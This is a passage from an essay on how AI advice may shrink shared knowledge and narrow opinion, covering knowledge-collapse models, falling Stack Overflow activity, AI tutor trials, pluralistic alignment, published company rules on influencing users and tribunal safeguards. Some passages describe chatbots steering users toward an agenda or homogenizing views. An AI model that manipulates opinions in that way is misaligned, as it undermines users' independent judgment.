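Everyone in the model is alike, lives for one period and learns only to make their own decisions. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real generations overlap. The title refers to research in evolutionary anthropology on how women past childbearing age help keep children alive and pass on what they know. Older experts similarly teach, correct mistakes and record knowledge for the benefit of others, so AI advice gives them no reason to stop.

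In the equations, a few committed people can prevent the collapse with even a small contribution of this kind, because the first additions to general knowledge are so valuable. Suppose that, in the case shown in the last row of the table, experts each period add less than 1% of the general knowledge that the whole community produced per period before AI. People then get the general part right about 81% of the time and both parts right 63% of the time, which is better than any result in the table.

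But young lawyers have learned from handling simple cases. If they let AI handle those cases, fewer of them may become experts, and what experts contribute would then shrink a generation later. Robbins proposes positions in fields such as medicine and law for senior practitioners who would check AI answers and feed their corrections back into the systems. Those positions would protect the supply of knowledge only as long as people still gained the experience to fill them.

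The elasticity of effort probably varies between fields. Licences, reputations and the risk of lawsuits push doctors to keep learning, while most tenants face none of these pressures. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the elasticity, although the result depends on it. They suggest following teams or firms that receive AI at different times and recording how much each contributes to public archives. That would show how contributions respond to AI adoption, which is not quite the elasticity in the model.

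Acemoglu and colleagues themselves relaxed some assumptions. If people can partly separate learning about their own case from general learning, collapse requires a higher elasticity. For example, if doubling a person's effort raises their contribution to general knowledge by only about 41%, the elasticity required for collapse rises from 4 to 8.

They also considered an AI that helps pool general knowledge, as a chatbot does when it explains deposit law. Welfare is still highest when the AI's accuracy is limited, unless pooling improves quickly enough as accuracy rises.

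The assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge is harder to defend. A tenant can get the money back by sending a letter that a chatbot wrote, without understanding the law. The fall to zero in the last row depends on assuming this can't happen. In the equations, the AI's advice remains just as accurate while human knowledge disappears, and decisions fail because people can no longer use the advice.

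Kallel and El Louadi add the more familiar worry that the AI will also run short of human knowledge to learn from. This makes the theory testable, because AI advice should eventually get worse in fields where people stop sharing what they know. The best-documented decline in sharing is in programming, yet AI has become far better at programming over the same years. One likely reason is that a computer can run a program and check the result, so AI developers depend less on people to supply the answers.

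### Knowledge that AI produces itself

The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is false in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November, OpenAI released a proof that settled how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

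AI has added to scientific knowledge too. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. They also argue that AI can help people share more of what they learn, for example by helping a doctor write up a difficult case for publication. If these contributions outweigh the effort that AI displaces, general knowledge grows.

Acemoglu and colleagues cover part of this in an extension that adds a fixed amount of AI-generated knowledge each period. General knowledge then never falls to zero, much as with Robbins's experts. More accurate personal advice still reduces human effort and lowers the total stock of general knowledge, as long as AI can't fully replace human learning. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to create new knowledge most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in games, algorithms and formal proofs.

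People learn how a rule works in practice locally by trying it. They find out, for example, whether landlords return deposits after one firm letter, or whether a court clerk rejects forms that lack a photograph. An AI agent could search court files or survey tenants, but somebody would have to give it access, and tenants would have to remember and report what happened. North's adaptive efficiency depends on this kind of local knowledge.

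AI-generated knowledge may therefore grow quickly in mathematics while knowledge of local institutions declines. A single total for "general knowledge" would hide the loss.

### Whether people still share what they learn

The strongest evidence that people share less comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of new questions was about 80% below its earlier trend.

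The researchers also used a language model to sort 54,600 Python programming questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to under 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. If Python followed the overall trend, the number of advanced questions still fell by roughly a quarter relative to that trend. Easy questions declined mostly on popular topics, which already had many answers for AI to learn from.

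Losing the hundredth version of a simple question does little harm, because the answer is already online. But answers go out of date as programming languages change, and Han and colleagues worry that beginners are losing an entry point to the field. Kallel and El Louadi note that some of the missing discussion may also have moved to private chats and company wikis. There the knowledge still exists, but outsiders can't find it.

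Reddit shows no comparable fall in posts. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 advice communities, including one for legal questions, with 90 hobby communities, over the six months after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. Relative to the hobby communities, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5%, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

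Ibrahim and Zaki also show that an existing trend can easily look like an effect of AI. Posts in communities for casual questions, such as requests for simple explanations, fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities. But the casual-question communities had already been losing about 18% a year before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, posts would fall by about 45% over three years, which would not be enough to explain the fall on Stack Overflow.

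The main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI and the models were much weaker. In a later comparison covering 2024 and 2025, posts in the advice communities were up by 24%. But by then Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and added AI summaries to its search results, so the effects are hard to separate. AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human-written ones, but detection software suggested that their share rose only two or three percentage points more than in the hobby communities.

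The sites may differ because people want different things from them. A programmer can run the AI's code and see whether it works. Someone with a legal problem may also want to hear from people who have been through it, and those accounts contain the local knowledge that AI has trouble producing.

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues say that people read and write fewer articles on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. They cite *Wikipedia contributions in the wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which two of them helped write. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the paper's findings on contributions as "bounded" effects.

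### What students learn from AI tutors

Falling contributions don't necessarily mean people learn less, because someone can study with a chatbot and never post anything. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) cites research in which AI help improved people's immediate performance but made them less engaged. It also cites older findings that more effortful learning can help people remember and apply more later, even when they do worse at first.

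Three randomized trials of AI tutors from 2026 point in different directions.

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor | Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
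| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university | Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations |

The gain in Sierra Leone was more than a typical year's progress, and stronger students gained most. Students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor, so that trial is weak evidence about the effects of regular use. The trials also differed in the students' ages, the tutors and how the researchers measured learning, so comparing them can't show why the results conflict.

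Teacher supervision is one plausible reason, since a teacher can make students attempt a problem before the tutor explains it, whereas a student working alone can ask for the answer. In the model of knowledge collapse, general explanations make effort more rewarding, while answers to a person's own problem replace that effort. The same chatbot can provide either, depending on what the user asks and how its developer has set it up.

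## Ways to keep advice and beliefs diverse

A rental deposit system runs more smoothly when landlords and tenants agree on what the rule is, and it improves faster when some of them doubt that the rule is good. Efforts to make AI advice more diverse should protect people's doubts about whether the rule is good while preserving their agreement on what the rule is.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast have a theory of why the agreement matters, which an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute applies to AI. In their theory, ordinary people do much of the enforcement of rules, by criticizing those who break them or refusing to deal with them. They can do this reliably only if they share a single scheme for deciding which behavior is acceptable and which is punishable. Hadfield and Weingast use the term "classification institution" for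 whatever supplies the scheme, such as a court, a legislature or a group's customs. If half the tenants in a town think it is wrong to charge for faded paint and half think it is normal, a landlord who charges for it risks little. But a group also has to revise its scheme as conditions change, and the essay argues that law lets it do so without losing order, as when a country starts requiring seatbelts from one day to the next.

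Chatbots can all give the same correct account of current deposit law with little harm. Variety is more useful in advice about whether the law is fair, what could replace it, and what to do when nobody is sure.

### Answers that present several positions

Pluralistic alignment means building models that reflect people's disagreements instead of giving everyone one preferred answer. It is meant to keep people from adopting the same beliefs because they get the same advice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates three aims that researchers often mix up. The table applies them to the question of whether landlords should be allowed to charge for repainting.

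| Aim | What the chatbot does | What a test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Overton (after the range of views a public finds acceptable) | Sets out the main positions in one answer | The answer covers positions that people really hold |
| Steerable | Answers from a viewpoint the user names, such as a tenants' union's | The answer is faithful to that viewpoint |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in some population do | The shares match |

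A distributional chatbot would keep a population's opinions varied, but each user might still hear only one side, largely by chance. A steerable one could serve communities with different values, but it could also tell people what they already believe. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this could create personalized echo chambers.

A model can also match the views of a whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. Suppose 80% of tenants and 20% of landlords want to ban repainting charges, and the two groups are the same size. A model that swapped the two percentages would still match the overall figure of 50%. Wu and Bodhwani use an example like this to argue that developers must state whose opinions they are trying to match. Their review covers 70 works, and none that met their criteria tested whether answers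 cover the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

Training a model to cover more positions seems feasible. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models trained to do this covered more perspectives, in shorter answers, than larger models that were only prompted to. Coverage is different from neutrality, since a bland answer can avoid offending anyone by leaving out most of what people think. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research by Poole-Dayan and others in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

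The main drawback is that users have more to read and have to judge it themselves. A tenant whose reply to the landlord is due tomorrow may not want to read four theories of tenancy law. Splitting the positions among several AI assistants doesn't remove this problem, because extra assistants can distract or overload people (*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, 2026).

### Whether these answers widen people's views

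Widening views can mean that each person considers more positions, or that a population holds more of them. A balanced answer could do the first while making people's opinions more alike. Suppose tenants rate a deposit law from 0 to 100, and a balanced answer moves each rating a fifth of the way toward 50. The tenants all know more arguments, but the spread of their ratings has shrunk by a fifth.

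The best evidence for the first effect comes from a pilot study of only 29 people, *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026). People who had to use AI considered more perspectives than those who weren't allowed to, by 1.13 standard deviations. These two groups had only nine and ten people, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.1 standard deviations. People who could choose whether to use AI considered no more perspectives than those who weren't allowed to, and the variety of counterarguments differed little among the three groups.

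Other experiments measured how far opinions moved. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot that opposed users' views shifted their opinions more than the other two types tested. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes a study in which several AI agents with distinct stances shifted opinions more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated users. The paper takes this as a sign that using several agents can expose people to more diverse perspectives. But a large shift can make a population's views more alike or less alike, so it doesn't show that they became more diverse.

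*DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring the spread of views. It compares chatbot conversations with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefings and discuss proposals in small groups. Across 4,088 conversations, the chatbots did not bring opposing views together as the polls had. This result is disappointing for people who hope AI will reconcile opponents, though it is mildly reassuring about the risk that AI makes everyone think alike.

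Telling a chatbot to disagree with users may have little extra effect. In the group discussions simulated in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, a chatbot instructed to disagree changed the outcome only slightly more than a neutral one, unless it also had the user's profile.

### Company rules on influencing users

AI companies also publish rules on how their models should treat users' opinions. These rules limit how far advice pushes beliefs in one direction and how much bargaining power a supplier gains by shaping that advice.

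Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. Anthropic's reason is that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid outcomes such as "a homogenization of views". The document also asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because its choice of answer is more like a policy than an individual decision.

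OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) forbids models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by stressing some viewpoints and omitting others. On most moral questions, a model should give the relevant context without taking a stance. Where a topic has several significant positions, it should present the strongest arguments for each and give each space in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. OpenAI adds that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic implicitly endorses the status quo.

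Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants its models to give balanced answers to every question. OpenAI warns against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, and Anthropic treats deliberately vague answers as a form of dishonesty.

Giving each view space in proportion to how widely it is accepted is usually sensible, but it favors currently accepted views. In 1970, an AI model following that rule would have given at most one sentence to the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. That might have been enough if the sentence had reached a doctor who doubted the accepted explanation and had a microscope to look for bacteria.

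Both companies also let businesses that build products on their models turn off balanced answers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It doesn't want outside customization to introduce such slants into its own ChatGPT, however. Anthropic gives debate practice as a reason to turn off balance, and it forbids businesses from giving users false information that could deceive them. A letting agency's chatbot could probably argue the landlord's side under either company's rules.

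#### Whether models comply

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the *Model Spec*. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading, which may have raised its own score. These are averages over every kind of rule, from formatting to safety, so they don't show how often the models were even-handed on contested questions. With fewer than three conversations per point on average, the test could measure that only roughly. Guo and Wolfe also advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

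Testers can't detect uniformity by grading one answer at a time. A chatbot could pass every such test while giving 100 million people the same three arguments for and against rent control. To detect this, testers would have to collect many answers from several companies' models and identify which arguments never appear.

#### The cost of holding back

A chatbot that avoids persuading people can leave their mistakes in place. In the experiment on financial misconceptions, only the chatbot told to correct them weakened people's belief in them. OpenAI lets its models explain that a theory has no factual support but tells them not to try to persuade the user. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, however, argues that if one side has better facts and arguments, those should persuade people, and that a news bot that could never change anyone's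 views would be dysfunctional. A chatbot can tell a tenant plainly that a court has ruled on faded paint and still let the tenant decide whether the ruling was fair.

### More suppliers and different ones

If three companies supply most of the advice, an obvious remedy is to have more companies supply it. Governments or universities could also pay for public models, and smaller developers could adapt open-weight models to a local language or a profession. These measures would aim to make the advice itself less similar.

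How much new suppliers would help depends on whether they make different mistakes. The earlier formula for counting independent opinions also works for advisors. The table uses it to show how many independent advisors a group of equally accurate suppliers is equivalent to.

| Suppliers | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Errors correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 |

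If the correlation between suppliers' advice is 0.5, going from three suppliers to 100 adds the equivalent of about half an independent advisor. Keeping three suppliers and reducing the correlation to 0.1 adds the equivalent of one.

New companies alone probably won't make AI advice much more diverse, since Chinese and American models already give similar answers to open-ended requests, and chatbots from different companies all tend to favor existing policies. *DeliberationBench* found no significant difference between models in how they affected people's views, although a larger study might find one. The companies' models did differ on contested economic propositions, so a wider choice of suppliers may already bring some variety there.

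AI suppliers' advice is more likely to differ if they train on different material or tune their models differently. Researchers most consistently attribute the narrow range of today's answers to tuning after the initial training, and an open-weight model lets anyone redo that stage without paying to train a model from scratch. The retuned model may still resemble the original. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites research in which the choice of base model sometimes mattered more than the demographic details in the prompt. Ten local chatbots built on one base model could therefore share many of its blind spots.

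New data should help more. A model trained on a city's own tribunal decisions would have evidence that general web text lacks. Local-language models could also add a missing local perspective, because Wright and colleagues found that models often describe a country as the English Wikipedia does rather than as the local edition does. This fits the theoretical work, in which local advisors did best when people relied on the source that knew the subject. The same theory also supports slower retraining in some conditions and, more controversially, deliberately less precise advice.

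Smaller suppliers will probably make more mistakes, at least outside their specialties. The government that pays for a public model may also try to influence it. Some communities, particularly indigenous groups, don't want developers to collect their data and opinions, so a developer can't always fill a gap by gathering more text.

Users can get some variety without switching AI providers. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes research in which people asked a model for 100 ideas, then told it to make them bolder and more different, and then to describe them. The ideas were nearly as varied as those from groups of people. The method is free, but it takes effort, and most people consult a chatbot to save effort.

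### Safeguards inside courts, councils and universities

An organization can protect independent judgment whichever chatbots its members use. It can keep their existing differences in belief long enough to expose an error, though it can't make a whole population's beliefs more varied.

The simplest safeguard is for people to write down their own view before consulting AI. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes a system that shows counterarguments only after the user commits to a position. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, similarly proposes that AI agents reviewing scientific papers record their assessments before seeing one another's.

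Suppose a rent tribunal has three members, each right 70% of the time, and an AI advisor that is right 80% of the time. All their errors are independent, and every case has two possible outcomes.

| Procedure | Tribunal is right |
|---|---|
| Members vote without the AI | 78% |
| Members all adopt the AI's answer | 80% |
| Members vote first, and the AI's answer stands unless all three chose the other outcome | 85% |

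All three members disagree with the AI in about 9% of cases, and they are right in about three-quarters of those. If they had read the AI's answer first and gone along with it, nobody would know which cases those were. Answering first helps less if the members learned their law from the same AI, because they then tend to make its mistakes.

A tribunal could also give each of its three members a different AI advisor. If each member followed an advisor that was right 80% of the time, and the advisors' errors were independent, the majority would be right 90% of the time. If half of each advisor's mistakes were ones that all three made, the majority would still be right 87% of the time. So using different advisors can help even when they share many of their errors. Törnberg would choose AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and record which model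 produced each review so that others can trace shared errors. If one advisor were far more accurate than the rest, a tribunal would do better to use only that one.

Protected dissent lets members who disagree publish their reasons without being punished. For example, Judge Henderson's dissent in the Anthropic case gives the full court a worked-out argument to consider if it rehears the case. Törnberg would go further and reward replication and substantive criticism alongside new research.

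These safeguards take time and can backfire. People who put a first guess in writing may defend it even if it is bad, so it may be better to keep the first vote private. Rewards for criticism can attract trivial objections, and Törnberg warns that giving authority to reviewers with the best records may encourage conformity. Törnberg applies some of these ideas in running a journal for AI agents, but presents them as hypotheses and wants researchers to test them on matched populations of agents. Courts could run a similar trial with people by having a random half of their panels vote before consulting AI, then comparing how often higher courts overturn each group's decisions.

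### Acting before habits harden

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that applies psychology to policy, thinks such measures will get harder to introduce. It describes a sequence in which people try AI casually, form a habit, arrange their work around it, and end up in organizations whose systems and culture are built around it. By then the practice is hard to replace, even with something better. For example, a court can decide before it buys an AI system that judges will record a view first. Once its staff start every file with an AI summary, the same rule would require redesigning the working day.

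In 2025 the team called the next 6 to 18 months decisive, a period that will end by mid-2027 at the latest. This was a judgment supported by comparisons such as the QWERTY keyboard, which survived although more efficient layouts existed. Since then, people have switched chatbots quite readily, as recent swings in market share show. But the habit of asking a chatbot first may be becoming harder to break, and switching chatbots doesn't weaken it.

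Adopting safeguards too quickly is also risky. If every court adopted the same untested safeguard this year, a flaw in it would affect them all, as a flaw in a shared chatbot would, and there would be no courts without the safeguard to compare them with. Different courts could instead try different safeguards for a limited time, which is closer to what North meant by adaptive efficiency.

### Whether diversity protects error

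Variety for its own sake can spread mistakes. If 30% of people wrongly believe that landlords may charge for faded paint, a chatbot that faithfully reproduced public opinion would give 30% of its users that wrong answer. Giving a discredited theory equal space in an answer would be only slightly better. Wu and Bodhwani partly accept this objection. They point out that a wide range of answers may reflect only uncertainty, and that answers should cluster where people strongly agree.

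Keeping advice varied only on open questions, the usual proposal, works for most questions. However, someone has to decide which questions are open, and harmful errors are often beliefs that nearly everyone considers settled. A better approach relies on the fact that a few dissenters are enough to correct an error. In the earlier example of the unlawful cleaning fee, 20 doubters among 1,000 tenants were enough to make a court case likely. A chatbot could tell all 1,000 that most landlords charge the fee, add that its legality is uncertain, and explain how to challenge it. Most tenants would pay, but a few would challenge the fee and find out whether it is legal. This spreads much less error than giving every view equal time, because it shows people how to test a belief instead of asking them to pick a side.

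### Who decides which views deserve a place

Every pluralistic method needs someone to choose the population, the list of positions or the limits of what is reasonable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* objects that these methods still define which perspectives are "in bounds" and may silence marginal ones. For example, an answer that balanced the landlords' federation against the largest tenants' union could leave out another tenants' group with an unusual proposal, such as abolishing deposits. This omission would be harder to notice than open bias because the answer would look fair.

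Companies know this power is awkward to hold. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level. But declining to choose doesn't avoid the problem, since a model trained with no thought for pluralism also includes some views and leaves out others. Published rules at least let outsiders see some of the choices and argue with them. Having several suppliers also helps if they set different limits.

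The Knight Institute essay suggests a more demanding standard, that a classification institution is democratic only if the people living under it can ultimately change it. The essay questions whether developers can collect a society's values once and build them into a model, because democracies keep revising their norms through argument and everyday behavior. A company that surveyed users about deposit law in 2026 and trained on the results would still fall short of that standard if tenants had no way to reopen the question in 2027.

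*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tested a way to let more people take part, in which AI agents deliberated on behalf of individuals. The 746 participants preferred this to giving their input to a single AI model, though most would still rather have taken part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The researchers also found signs that a person's influence could depend on how they prompted their agent, which would favor the same skilled users who already get better bargains.
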